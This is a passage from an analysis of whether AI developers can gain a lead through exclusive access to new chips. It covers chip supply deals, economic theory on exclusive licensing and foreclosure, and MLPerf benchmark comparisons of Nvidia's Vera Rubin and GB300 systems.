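Nvidia and OpenAI never turned the letter into a binding contract. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed instead to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in an ordinary funding round, alongside Amazon and SoftBank. OpenAI said it would use 3 GW of Nvidia capacity for inference and 2 GW of Vera Rubin systems for training. Neither company announced a limit on Nvidia's sales to other customers.

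In November 2025, Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. A company with shares in both developers has less reason to withhold chips from either.

Smaller developers have made similar deals. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, agreed in March 2026 to deploy at least 1 GW of Vera Rubin systems from early 2027, and Nvidia invested in the company. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, arranged in April 2025 to use Google's TPUs. Reuters reported that month that Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in it. For a start-up, such a deal mainly secures chips that larger customers might otherwise buy, and doesn't provide anything its rivals lack.

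Some of these contracts may contain unpublished exclusivity terms. Coverage of the Cerebras deal in January 2026 gave its size and approximate value, but the public learned about the named competitors only from the April filing. A press release that mentions no exclusivity is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The vendors' later sales are more informative, because AMD and Nvidia kept selling the same chip generations to OpenAI's largest rivals, so any hidden restriction must be narrow or short.

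### Who got the first Vera Rubin systems

The first deliveries of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems are a good test of whether the company gives anyone a long head start. In January 2026, Nvidia named eight cloud companies that would be among the first to offer the systems: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. Five of the eight had racks running by mid-November.

OpenAI used a test machine in Nvidia's laboratory in July, but this gave it no clear head start because the leading clouds had begun to receive Vera Rubin systems in June. No public evidence suggests that, at any point, only one frontier developer had useful quantities of them.

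The order of delivery matters less than the number of chips when production rises this quickly. Suppose Nvidia had made 5,000 Rubin GPUs in the first month and delivered all of them to one developer. At December's rate of about 72,000 a month, a rival that received a fifth of the output would get about 14,400 a month, nearly three times as many. To hold its lead, the first developer would also need a large allocation in later months. None of the published contracts gives a developer a fixed share of Nvidia's output.

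### Chips that developers design for themselves

A company that designs its own chip can keep it from rivals without a vendor's permission. Google began using TPUs in its data centers in 2015, revealed them in 2016, and let outside customers rent them in early 2018, so it had sole use for around three years, the longest period of any case here. Few companies were training large models then, so Google's lead hurt rivals less than a similar one would now.

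Google has since become a major supplier to its competitors. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than 1 GW of computing capacity due in 2026. Google could have kept those chips for its own developer, Google DeepMind, but it evidently preferred the revenue. It also owns a stake in Anthropic.

New TPU generations may still give Google a short head start. It announced the TPUv7 in April 2025 and made it generally available to cloud customers that November. Its lead with that chip was roughly seven months at most, because Google would have needed part of that time to build and install its own chips.

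Similarly, working closely with Amazon on its Trainium chip did not allow Anthropic to keep OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, from using it. Anthropic was Trainium's most important outside user and advised Amazon on the chip's design. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity as Amazon prepared to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

OpenAI is developing its own accelerator, Jalapeño. In October 2025, it announced a plan with Broadcom to deploy 10 GW of OpenAI-designed accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Anthropic is at an earlier stage and has held talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Samsung has its own foundry and also makes HBM, so using it could make Anthropic less dependent on TSMC. The talks may lead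 to nothing, and a chip that has yet to reach tape-out is unlikely to provide much computing power within a year.

Sole use of a chip gives a developer little advantage if rivals can buy a better one. Nvidia has improved its hardware and software over many generations, and a developer's first chip may well be slower or harder to program. That chip can still be worthwhile if it lowers the cost of inference or adds to the number of chips the developer could get from Nvidia. But if Jalapeño follows the usual design, OpenAI would need the same scarce packaging and memory as everyone else.

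### Sole use of a data center

Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which also owns the rival developer SpaceXAI. The deal gives Anthropic sole use of the data center, but others can still buy or rent the same GPU models elsewhere. It shows that sole access to a new generation of chips may not be the quickest way to gain on a competitor.

The site's 220,000 GPUs come to 57% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024, if each counts as one H100-equivalent. That is probably an underestimate, because some of the GPUs are newer than Hopper. Anthropic got all of the site's capacity in one contract, with the chips already installed and the power connected. A developer waiting for 50,000 of the newest chips could easily have had less computing power in the summer of 2026.

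The deal also shows that the rental gap in named-competitor clauses is real, since even a company with its own frontier developer may choose to rent chips to a competitor for the income.

### Apple's early hold on 3-nanometer chips

The best precedent comes from smartphones. TSMC began volume production on its 3-nanometer process at the end of December 2022, and press reports in 2023 put Apple's share of the early output at around 90%. Apple used the process for the iPhone 15 Pro's chip in September 2023 and for new Mac processors that October.

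Qualcomm and MediaTek, which supply processors for most expensive Android phones, used TSMC's older 4-nanometer process for the chips they released that autumn. Intel released a laptop processor made on the 3-nanometer process in September 2024, and Qualcomm and MediaTek moved to it a month later. Measured by products on sale, Apple's exclusivity therefore lasted about a year.

No published contract barred TSMC from serving others. Apple could place huge orders early, while Intel had delayed a product that would have used the process. Some rivals seem to have preferred to wait for a second version of the process that was cheaper and easier to manufacture with. Apple reportedly also paid only for working chips, so TSMC bore the cost of defective ones. Apple's size thus got it favorable terms as well as early access, much as OpenAI's order did at Cerebras.

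Apple had a year's lead in manufacturing, but its rivals made up much of the difference through design. MediaTek's 2023 chip, made with the older process, used eight larger cores and dropped the small, power-saving ones that phone processors normally include. It matched or beat Apple's chip in common tests that use all the cores at once, although Apple stayed well ahead on tasks that use only one.

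The Apple case is better evidence of how long a big buyer can keep a new technology to itself than of what that exclusivity would be worth in AI. A phone needs one processor, and a customer who prefers Android may not care which manufacturing process made it. An AI developer can use every additional chip it gets, and may use them to improve its next model.

### The main arrangements compared

| Buyer and supplier | Chip | Kind of access | Duration | What the buyer gave |
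|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Cerebras | Wafer-sized inference chips, 750 MW | Named-competitor clause | No end date in the published warning; deliveries from 2026 to 2028 | Order of more than $20 billion and a $1 billion loan |
| Amazon and Cerebras | Wafer-sized inference chips | Exclusivity of unstated scope | Unstated; the initial lease lasts several years | Multi-year lease |
| OpenAI and AMD | MI450 and later generations, 6 GW | Volume, no known exclusivity | Several years from late 2026 | Purchase commitment |
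| OpenAI and Nvidia | Nvidia systems, including 2 GW of Vera Rubin for training | Volume, no known exclusivity | No known window | Planned use of 5 GW; Nvidia also bought $30 billion of its shares |
| Thinking Machines and Nvidia | Vera Rubin, at least 1 GW | Volume, no known exclusivity | From early 2027 | Commitment to deploy; Nvidia also took a stake |
| Safe Superintelligence and Google | TPUs | Rental, no known exclusivity | From April 2025 | Terms not announced |
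| Google, for itself | Early TPUs | Sole use by design | About three years, from 2015 to early 2018 | Cost of developing the chip |
| OpenAI, for itself | Jalapeño | Sole use by design | As long as OpenAI chooses | Cost of developing the chip |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Over 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, mostly Hopper | Sole use of one site | From May 2026 | Rent |
| Apple and TSMC | Chips on the first 3-nanometer process | Most of the early output | About a year | Very large early orders |

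## When a chip maker gains by selling to one developer alone

Cerebras agreed to limit its dealings with some of OpenAI's rivals, while Nvidia sells to both OpenAI and its rivals. Economists worked out much of the theory behind this choice in the 1980s. They mostly studied patents, but a patent license is similar to a scarce chip because a buyer may value either one more if its competitors can't get it.

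### One buyer or two

Suppose a vendor has a new chip and two developers want it. A developer that has the chip to itself earns an extra $10 billion. If both have it, they compete for the same customers and earn an extra $3 billion each. A vendor that can charge each buyer its full gain collects $10 billion from one developer or $6 billion from two, so it prefers exclusivity. But if the developers serve mostly different customers and would earn $6 billion each, the vendor collects $12 billion by selling to both. (The example ignores the cost of making the chips.)

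Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, studied a research lab that licenses an invention to competing firms. How much one firm will pay depends on which others get a license, so the lab can earn more than it would by selling to any firm that will pay a posted price. They also found that the lab typically has too little incentive to spread its invention.

A developer may also lose money if its rival gets the chip and it doesn't. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia's customers saw each chip as an advantage for themselves and a disadvantage for rivals that went without. Suppose the developer without the chip loses $2 billion. Each developer would then pay $12 billion for sole use, or $5 billion to avoid being the only one without it. The vendor still earns more from exclusivity, but the gap is only $2 billion, because selling to both brings in $10 billion. If the loss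 is $5 billion, sole use brings in $15 billion and selling to both brings in $16 billion. So when developers fear a large enough loss from going without, the vendor can earn more by selling to all of them than by excluding anyone.

The vendor may also compete with its customers, as Google does when it rents TPUs to Anthropic. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) found that a firm in this position keeps major innovations to itself but tends to license minor ones to equally efficient rivals. Google's willingness to share TPUs suggests that it considers them only modestly better than the chips Anthropic could get elsewhere. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it recovers some of the profit it loses by helping a rival.

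### Why a leader may outbid a challenger

In the classic argument, published in 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery imagined a monopolist and a newcomer bidding for a patent, with the highest bidder certain to win. To apply this to chips, suppose the leading AI developer earns $10 billion while no one can match it. If a challenger gets the new chip, competition pushes prices down, and the leader earns $4 billion and the challenger $3 billion. The challenger will therefore pay up to $3 billion for the chip. The leader will pay up to $6 billion to keep the challenger from getting it, even if the leader has little use for the chip itself.

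Gilbert (2006) later explained in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the argument rests on strong assumptions. If the new technology makes the old one worthless, the challenger could earn as much as the leader and would bid as much. The leader must also be a monopolist, and the challenger must have no other way to enter the market. Neither of these last two conditions describes AI very well. If OpenAI paid to keep a chip from a newcomer, Anthropic and Google would benefit without sharing the cost, and the newcomer could still look for Nvidia chips or TPUs.

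Uncertainty can weaken the incumbent's incentive too. Reinganum (1984) showed in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, that the incumbent wins the patent less than half the time when success is uncertain. The incumbent has less to gain because the invention would partly replace its existing profits. But as Gilbert points out, the incumbent may still invest more than twice as fast as a newcomer when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. New chip generations usually fit this description better, because the previous generation keeps working.

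The objection that matters most for chips comes from Salant (1982), who pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the original result assumes the winner can't sell the patent afterward. If the winner can sell it, the firm that is better at developing the technology always wins the race, and the incumbent never patents just to block others. Chips are easy to rent out, even to a competitor, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, so a leader that hoards them has to keep turning down rivals' offers to rent them.

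### Making rivals pay more

A developer might want exclusivity even if the chip barely improves its own models, because denying the chip to rivals can raise their costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this kind of strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The predatory firm may never recover its losses, while a firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they stay in the market.

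The strategy pays if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose an exclusivity contract adds $1 to a developer's cost of serving a million words and $4 to its rivals' cost. If the rivals raise their prices and the market price rises by $2, the developer makes an extra $1 on every million words. If investors cover the rivals' losses and the market price doesn't change, the developer loses $1 on every million words. That is a real possibility in AI, although the rivals would still have less money for research.

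Salop and Scheffman's examples of raising rivals' costs include persuading suppliers to refuse a rival or offer it worse terms. A firm can do this without wanting the product. Alcoa, which once dominated American aluminum production, reportedly paid power companies to promise not to supply other aluminum makers, while buying no electricity from those companies. An ordinary exclusive purchase raises rivals' costs only if it removes more supply than demand from the rest of the market.

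### Why a promise of exclusivity is hard to believe

Even when exclusivity would pay, the vendor has to convince the buyer that it will last. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) explains why this is difficult. In the first example, once the vendor has sold the chip to one developer for $10 billion, it can collect another $3 billion by selling to the second. The first developer's gain then falls to $3 billion, which leaves it with a $7 billion loss. A developer that foresees this offers only $3 billion at the start, so the vendor sells to both and collects $6 billion instead of $10 billion.

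Hart and Tirole give several reasons why a contract might not solve the problem. The buyer may be unable to monitor the vendor's shipments, a third party may resell the product, and courts may refuse to enforce the contract. A limit on quantity is harder to police than a complete ban, since the buyer may not be able to tell whether a rival received 100 units or 200.

A complete ban is probably easier to monitor for AI chips than for most goods, because a data center with tens of thousands of accelerators is hard to hide. Rentals are harder to police, because a buyer can see that a cloud company has the chips but not which developer is using them.

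A merger works better than a contract in this model. Once the vendor and the developer share their profits, every chip they sell to a rival hurts their own business. This is one attraction of designing chips in-house. Buying shares is a partial substitute, but its effect depends on which company owns shares in the other. OpenAI's warrant gives it a stake in Cerebras, so OpenAI would benefit a little if Cerebras sold to a rival, but Cerebras wouldn't share OpenAI's losses. Apart from the contract itself, Cerebras's main reason to keep its promise is probably the hope of more orders from OpenAI.

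Hart and Tirole also considered suppliers that can't make enough for everyone, which is close to the situation in AI. A supplier that merges with one customer sends its scarce output to that customer, and the customer's rival may respond by merging with another supplier. In this case the larger supplier has the stronger incentive to merge, which in AI would be Nvidia rather than a small company such as Cerebras. Nvidia has not taken over a frontier developer, so other factors must outweigh this incentive.

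### What is different about AI chips

The shortage means a vendor loses fewer sales by committing to one buyer. If it can produce only 100,000 chips, adding a second customer splits the batch without increasing sales. Huang said that supplies of Blackwell and Vera Rubin were still constrained and that the shortage would continue, according to Herald Business' *GTC Taipei 2026 media briefing* (2026). But the vendor avoids losing sales only if one buyer can take everything. OpenAI's order was large enough to use up Cerebras's planned capacity, but Nvidia's data center sales are running at more than $430 billion a year, and no developer could plausibly pay for all of that.

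A new chip maker also needs cash before it has many chips to sell, and a well-known customer to show other buyers that its chips work. OpenAI gave Cerebras a loan and a very large order. Cerebras gave up possible sales to OpenAI's rivals, but those companies might never have bought much from a small supplier.

Nvidia has more to fear from a single powerful buyer. If it sold to only one developer, that developer could demand lower prices, and Nvidia would struggle to replace it quickly. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nvidia deliberately gives scarce chips to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to keep the market divided. Huang rejected this, but said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support and that Nvidia had helped Nscale and Nebius grow.

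Developers that can't get Nvidia's chips will also build their systems around someone else's. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had not been in a position to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic when the company needed the money. Google and Amazon invested, and in return Anthropic used their chips. Huang called this his mistake and said that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. That is surely an exaggeration, given how many TPUs Google uses itself. Still, if Nvidia strengthened two competing chips just by failing to finance one developer, deliberately excluding a developer could hurt it even more.

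Software gives Nvidia another reason to sell widely. Programmers prefer to write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, partly because it runs on several hundred million GPUs. Economides (1994), in *Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter*, showed that when a product becomes more valuable as its sales grow, the only firm with the technology may gain by sharing it with competitors for free. Nvidia sells to customers rather than competitors, but it benefits similarly from a large user base. The effect may be weaker among frontier developers because, as Patel pointed out to Huang, they can afford to write their own low-level software for other chips.

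### Which vendors have sold exclusivity

These forces suggest that challengers will sell exclusivity and that the dominant vendor will sell to many developers. Nvidia fits this prediction because it supplies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller developers. Cerebras, a challenger, also fits because it has agreed to exclusivity terms with both OpenAI and Amazon.

The Information noted that OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is dated the day news broke of Nvidia's deal with Groq. Two of the best-known independent makers of very fast inference chips tied themselves to larger companies on the same day. Nvidia's deal can't have prompted OpenAI's negotiations, because OpenAI and Cerebras already had a term sheet.

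Nvidia's challengers do not always sell to one developer alone. AMD offered OpenAI shares to win its order, but still sold the same chips to Meta. Amazon supplies its Trainium chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both vendors are large enough to survive without any one AI customer, and both need more programmers to learn their chips if they are to catch up with Nvidia.

Exclusive deals therefore seem easier to predict from a chip vendor's size relative to a single order than from whether the vendor is a challenger. The most likely sellers are start-ups whose entire output one developer could buy. This rule is tentative because it rests on a handful of deals, and Cerebras is the only independent chip vendor known to have accepted limits on selling to other developers.

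### How Nvidia says it allocates chips

Nvidia has described its policy in similar terms for years. "We allocate fairly," Huang told investors in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). After announcing its plan to invest in OpenAI, Nvidia promised to keep treating every customer as a priority, "with or without any equity stake." Tom's Hardware suspected that the statement was partly meant to stop other customers from looking for other suppliers.

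Huang gave Patel a more detailed account of how Nvidia allocates its chips. Nvidia first works with customers to forecast how many chips they will need. Customers then place purchase orders, and Nvidia generally fills them in the order they arrive, though it may serve someone else first if a customer's data center isn't ready. Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder or raises a quoted price because demand has gone up, since he wanted customers to be able to depend on it. He also disputed Larry Ellison's story that Ellison and Elon Musk had begged him for GPUs over dinner. Huang said that the three did have dinner, but that Ellison and Musk only had to place an order.

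A vendor has much less reason to sell exclusive access if its price per chip is fixed. In the first example, the vendor prefers one buyer only because it can charge that buyer $10 billion. If it charges everyone the same price per chip and sells out anyway, it earns nothing extra from exclusivity.

Filling orders in sequence doesn't guarantee equal access, though. A developer that orders early, and has the money to pay for the chips and the buildings to house them, can still make its rivals wait. At December's rate of about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, an order for 100,000 would delay the next customer by about six weeks if Nvidia strictly followed the queue. A six-month delay would require an order for 432,000.

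The exception for unfinished data centers also gives Nvidia a lot of discretion, and outsiders can't check how Nvidia uses it. In its investments, at least, Nvidia doesn't seem to favor one developer. Huang said the company tries to invest in all the leading model companies and avoids picking winners. But he has since resigned, and his successor could change the policy.

### Whether exclusivity pays for better chips

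Exclusivity can also have a more respectable purpose, which is to encourage developers to invest in improving a vendor's chip. Without it, a developer may decide not to fund the improvements because it worries that the vendor will sell the improved chip to its rivals.

Segal and Whinston (2000) found in *Exclusive Contracts and Protection of Investments* that this defense works only for some investments. Their model ties a buyer to one seller, but the same reasoning applies when a contract ties a vendor to one developer. Suppose the two can create $20 billion by working together, and the vendor could get $8 billion by selling to the developer's rivals instead. If they split the remaining $12 billion equally, the vendor gets $14 billion and the developer gets $6 billion. Exclusivity removes the vendor's alternative, so each gets $10 billion.

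Now suppose the developer can make an investment that raises the $20 billion to $24 billion. What it gains depends on what the investment does to the vendor's alternative:

| Effect on the vendor's $8 billion alternative | Developer's gain without exclusivity | Developer's gain with exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Rises by $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
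| Falls by $2 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |

If the investment helps only the two partners, exclusivity gives the developer a larger share of the money but no extra reason to invest. Exclusivity encourages investments that would also help the vendor serve rivals. In *Procompetitive Justifications for Exclusive Contracts*, Georgiadis uses a simplified version of the model to show that it discourages investments that make the chip less useful to rivals.

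The defense could well apply to OpenAI's loan to Cerebras, because Cerebras could use the extra manufacturing and data center capacity to serve other developers. It is unlikely to apply to adapting an OpenAI model to run on Cerebras chips, since rivals would get nothing from that work. Whether it applies to joint design depends on what is designed. A general improvement to the chip would help everyone, while a feature that suits only OpenAI's models might make the chip worse for others.

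Other economists think exclusivity can encourage even investments that are useful only to the partners. In *Please Hold Me UP* (2003), de Meza and Selvaggi modeled a single supplier that promises one of two buyers not to sell to the other. The excluded buyer invests less, which leads the protected buyer to invest more, and one large investment can be worth more than two small ones. In a later version, *Exclusive contracts foster relationship-specific investment* (2007), they warned that the protected buyer may invest too much.

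Their 2003 model assumes that the buyers sell in separate markets, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly. It therefore leaves out the harm to customers when a competitor falls behind. Groves's *Exclusivity, competition and the irrelevance of internal investment* models two competing suppliers and two competing buyers, and again finds that exclusivity has no effect on investments useful only to the partners. AI has several chip vendors and several developers, so this model is probably the closer match, though a severe shortage makes each vendor harder to replace.

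Anyone who makes this defense for Cerebras also has to explain why OpenAI needed exclusivity when it was already getting interest on its loan and a warrant for Cerebras's shares. AMD gave OpenAI a similar warrant, and the two companies planned several generations of chips together without any known exclusivity. OpenAI may have had good reason to protect its loan for a few years, but that reason gets weaker once Cerebras has repaid the loan.

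## How much a new chip generation adds in measured tests

Early access to a chip is worth paying for only if the chip does a developer's work much faster than the one its rivals can buy. Before Vera Rubin's launch, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* described the Rubin rack as supposedly over three times faster than Blackwell. In tests published since September 2026, Vera Rubin has been 1.4 to 2 times as fast in training as its predecessor, the GB300 (a rack of 72 improved Blackwell GPUs), and up to 3.7 times as fast in inference.

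### Peak speed and delivered speed

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if its arithmetic units never had to wait. In practice they wait for data from memory, results from other chips and instructions from an ordinary processor. Delivered speed is the speed the chip reaches with these waits included, and it can change a lot even when the peak doesn't. In the three months before June 2026, NVIDIA raised the delivered speed of the same GB300 chip on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations a second per GPU. New software removed pauses when the GPU had waited for the processor. Another change let chips exchange data while still calculating, which added 8%.

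Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A chip can process more numbers a second at 4 bits than at 8 or 16, but the coarser rounding can make the model learn less well. Nvidia has used a 4-bit format to train its 550-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to its *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. A developer whose methods need 8 bits gets no benefit from a higher 4-bit peak.

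### How MLPerf measures speed

The best-known public tests of how fast AI hardware runs in practice are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. Fast but inaccurate arithmetic doesn't earn a chip a better result, because the model would take longer to reach that level.

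According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each company repeats the run several times, drops the fastest and slowest results, and averages the rest. Most results are still uncertain by about 5% either way. In the "closed" division, which is meant for comparing hardware, everyone must use the same model.

The inference benchmark fixes the model, the data and the required accuracy, then measures throughput, usually in tokens per second. Some tests give the system all its requests at once, while others send them over time and require quick responses. Companies tune their software heavily for these tests, and MLCommons' announcement of the September results gave no prices or energy figures, as Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) points out. The results are therefore closer to a chip's best performance than to what an ordinary customer gets.

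### Training results

In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published Vera Rubin's first training results. Each comparison with the GB300 uses the same number of GPUs.

| Test | What the system trains | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Large language model | 1,024 | 2x |
| gpt-oss 20B | Small language model | 64 | 1.6x |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small language model | 72 | 1.6x |
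| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Adjustment of an existing language model | 72 | 1.5x |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5x |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Large language model, by reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4x |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 128 | 1.4x |

The median gain is 1.5x. On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin cut the time from 8.03 minutes to 4.14, a 1.94x gain. If each time could be off by 5%, the true gain could be between about 1.75x and 2.15x.

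DeepSeek-V3 may benefit most because it puts the heaviest load on the links between chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts. These parts sit on different chips, which have to exchange a lot of data. gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 have the same kind of design but gained less. Their tests used 64 GPUs, few enough to fit in one rack, while the DeepSeek-V3 test needed at least 15 racks. Rubin's advantage may therefore be larger when a job covers many racks, as frontier training does.

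Rubin's gain in the Qwen3.5 test was only 1.4x, which is less encouraging for a developer hoping to take a lead. The test uses reinforcement learning, a form of training on graded attempts that developers increasingly rely on. The gain was this low even though reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, where Rubin does best.

The GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, the first Blackwell rack, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. At best, this upgrade within one generation gave about the same speedup as the step to Rubin gave on most tests. The GB300 has more memory, faster 4-bit arithmetic and a higher power limit than the GB200. A rival without access to Rubin could make up much of the difference by replacing its GB200s with GB300s.

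A rival can also make up for older chips by using more of them. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 time in the November round came from 10,240 of the older GB300 GPUs, while Nvidia's largest Rubin result in that test used 1,024 GPUs. Going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, so speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. That may not hold for frontier runs, which can use a hundred times as many GPUs and last for weeks or months.

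Customers' reports on earlier chips vary even more than the benchmarks. Nvidia says that Thinking Machines Lab trained and served models twice as fast on the GB300 as on the previous generation, and that the developer Cohere trained three times as fast on the GB200. Higgsfield, a video company, cut its training time by 30% on Blackwell chips, a speedup of about 1.4x. Vendors tend to publicize their most satisfied customers, so typical gains may be lower.

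### Inference results

In Rubin's first inference results, from September 2026, its throughput was at most 3.7 times that of the GB300. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a report from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, put 72 Rubin GPUs 95% ahead of the GB300, apparently on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The highest total throughput on that model came from 512 of AMD's MI355X chips, so in inference too, a large number of other chips can beat a small number of Rubins.

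Inference gains more than training partly because of memory. To produce a token, a system has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can read them once for many users. But it also has to store working data for each conversation, and conversations with AI agents can be very long. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the data for MLPerf Endpoints, a newer inference test, the median length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Rubin's newer memory and faster links help it serve more of these conversations at once.

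The most dramatic result comes from that test, in which agents do coding and office work. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a provisional gain of more than 10x in throughput per watt on Kimi K3, a large open model. The two systems ran under quite different conditions:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
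| Tokens a second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens a second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time within which 90% of answers began | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

These figures work out to 11 times the throughput per kilowatt and 28 times the throughput per GPU. However, the comparison required at least 50 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, the GB300 handled only one request per GPU, so it lost most of the benefit of serving many users together. A developer that could accept slower answers would probably see a much smaller gap. Some of the gain came from software that might also help the GB300.

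Nvidia reports gains of 5x to 10x per kilowatt across Kimi K3 and two smaller models. Rubin is clearly much better at serving agents quickly, but the 28x figure is a poor estimate of what it would add to a developer's whole inference business.

### Gains per watt and per dollar

A faster chip may also use more power and cost more. To find the gain that matters to a developer short of electricity or money, divide the gain in speed by the increase in power or price:

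gain per watt = gain in speed ÷ increase in power

gain per dollar = gain in speed ÷ increase in price

The Kimi K3 figures imply about 3.2 kW for each Rubin GPU, including its share of the rest of the system, and 1.25 kW for each GB300 GPU. At those rates, a 100 MW site could run about 32,000 Rubins or 80,000 GB300s. For Kimi K3, the Rubins would still produce 11 times as many tokens as the GB300s. For training, if each Rubin were twice as fast as a GB300, the 32,000 Rubins would do the work of only 64,000 GB300s, less than the site would get from running 80,000 GB300s.

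That calculation probably underestimates Rubin, because a GB300 system handling only 48 requests may need much less power than one training a model. If Rubin needs 1.5 times the power in training, the median training gain of 1.5x disappears when measured per watt, and the 2x gain on DeepSeek-V3 shrinks to 1.33x. A developer with a fixed power supply therefore has good reason to want Rubin for inference, but possibly little reason to want it for training.

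A higher price also reduces the gain. If a Rubin GPU costs 1.5 times as much as a GB300, the best September inference result falls from 3.7x to about 2.5x per dollar, and the typical training gain again disappears. Actual prices depend on private contracts. Epoch AI estimates that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips improves by about 30% a year on average over the long run. At that rate, a developer limited by money gets about 14% more computing power per dollar from chips six months newer, and 30% more from chips a year newer.

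Gain per GPU matters most when a vendor rations its chips and the buyer has spare money and power. This has been common during the shortage, and it is when early access to Rubin is most valuable. Once a developer has filled its data centers, gain per watt is the better measure, because getting a new power connection usually takes far longer than exclusive access lasts.

### Why early chips deliver less

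The first buyers of a new chip generation get its least mature software. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported that the GB300's throughput on one DeepSeek-R1 test had risen by up to 2.7x in six months on the same hardware. A developer with exclusive access to the GB300 for those six months would have started at little more than a third of the speed that rivals got when they gained access. The developer's engineers would have gained experience with the chip, but they would have spent much of their head start waiting for better software.

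Rubin seems to have had a better start. It completed all seven training tests the first time it was tested, and Nvidia calls its software "highly mature," but newer software has since improved Rubin's times on three of the tests. The published results also came three to five months after cloud companies began receiving Rubin systems, so the earliest users may have had slower performance.

Faults matter more in training than in inference. Thousands of chips work on the same training job, so when one fails, the run may have to stop and resume from a saved snapshot. An inference service can send requests to other machines instead. If each GPU failed once every five years on average, a training run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 26 minutes. If each restart took five minutes, the run would lose roughly a fifth of its time. With a new design that failed twice as often, it would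 lose well over a third. Nvidia's systems can route around some faults without stopping, so real losses may be much smaller.

Manufacturing problems can reduce the number of chips as well as their speed. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that it had changed one of Blackwell's masks so that more of the chips would work. Overheating racks reportedly delayed installations in early 2025. Vera Rubin's production has grown faster than Blackwell's, though Nvidia has reportedly delayed some later Rubin racks.

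Even working racks need a building that can power and cool them. At 3.2 kW per GPU, a full Vera Rubin rack would use about 227 kW, all of which turns into heat. An older data center may lack the liquid cooling and heavy cabling for that, so its owner would have to rebuild it or leave much of the floor empty. Developers can avoid this problem by planning their buildings around the new racks, but they may be unprepared if they get an early allocation unexpectedly.

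### The likely advantage in the first six months

The training tests show a speedup of 1.4x to 2x per GPU, and the September inference tests show roughly 1.95x to 3.7x. If faults and less careful tuning reduce that speed by a tenth for an early user, the advantage over the GB300 falls to about 1.3x to 1.8x in training and 1.8x to 3.3x in inference. Agents that need fast answers from very large models could gain considerably more.

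The one-tenth loss of speed is a guess, and a troubled launch could cause a larger one. If an early user lost a third of the speed, the training advantage would be at most 1.3x and could disappear, while the inference advantage would still be 1.3x to 2.5x. The case for early access is therefore much safer for inference than for training.

These gains are per working GPU, and new chips make up only part of a developer's fleet. Suppose a developer with a million GB300s gets a fifth of Nvidia's Rubin output for six months at December's rate, or about 86,000 GPUs. A rival with the same fleet gets 86,000 more GB300s instead. After six months, the first developer has only 2% to 6% more computing power for training than the rival. If it uses the Rubins for inference, each one can free about two or three GB300s for research, and its advantage rises to between 6% and 18%. This works only if the developer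 has that much inference to move and controls the older chips that were running it.

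## How many months of lead a head start in hardware buys

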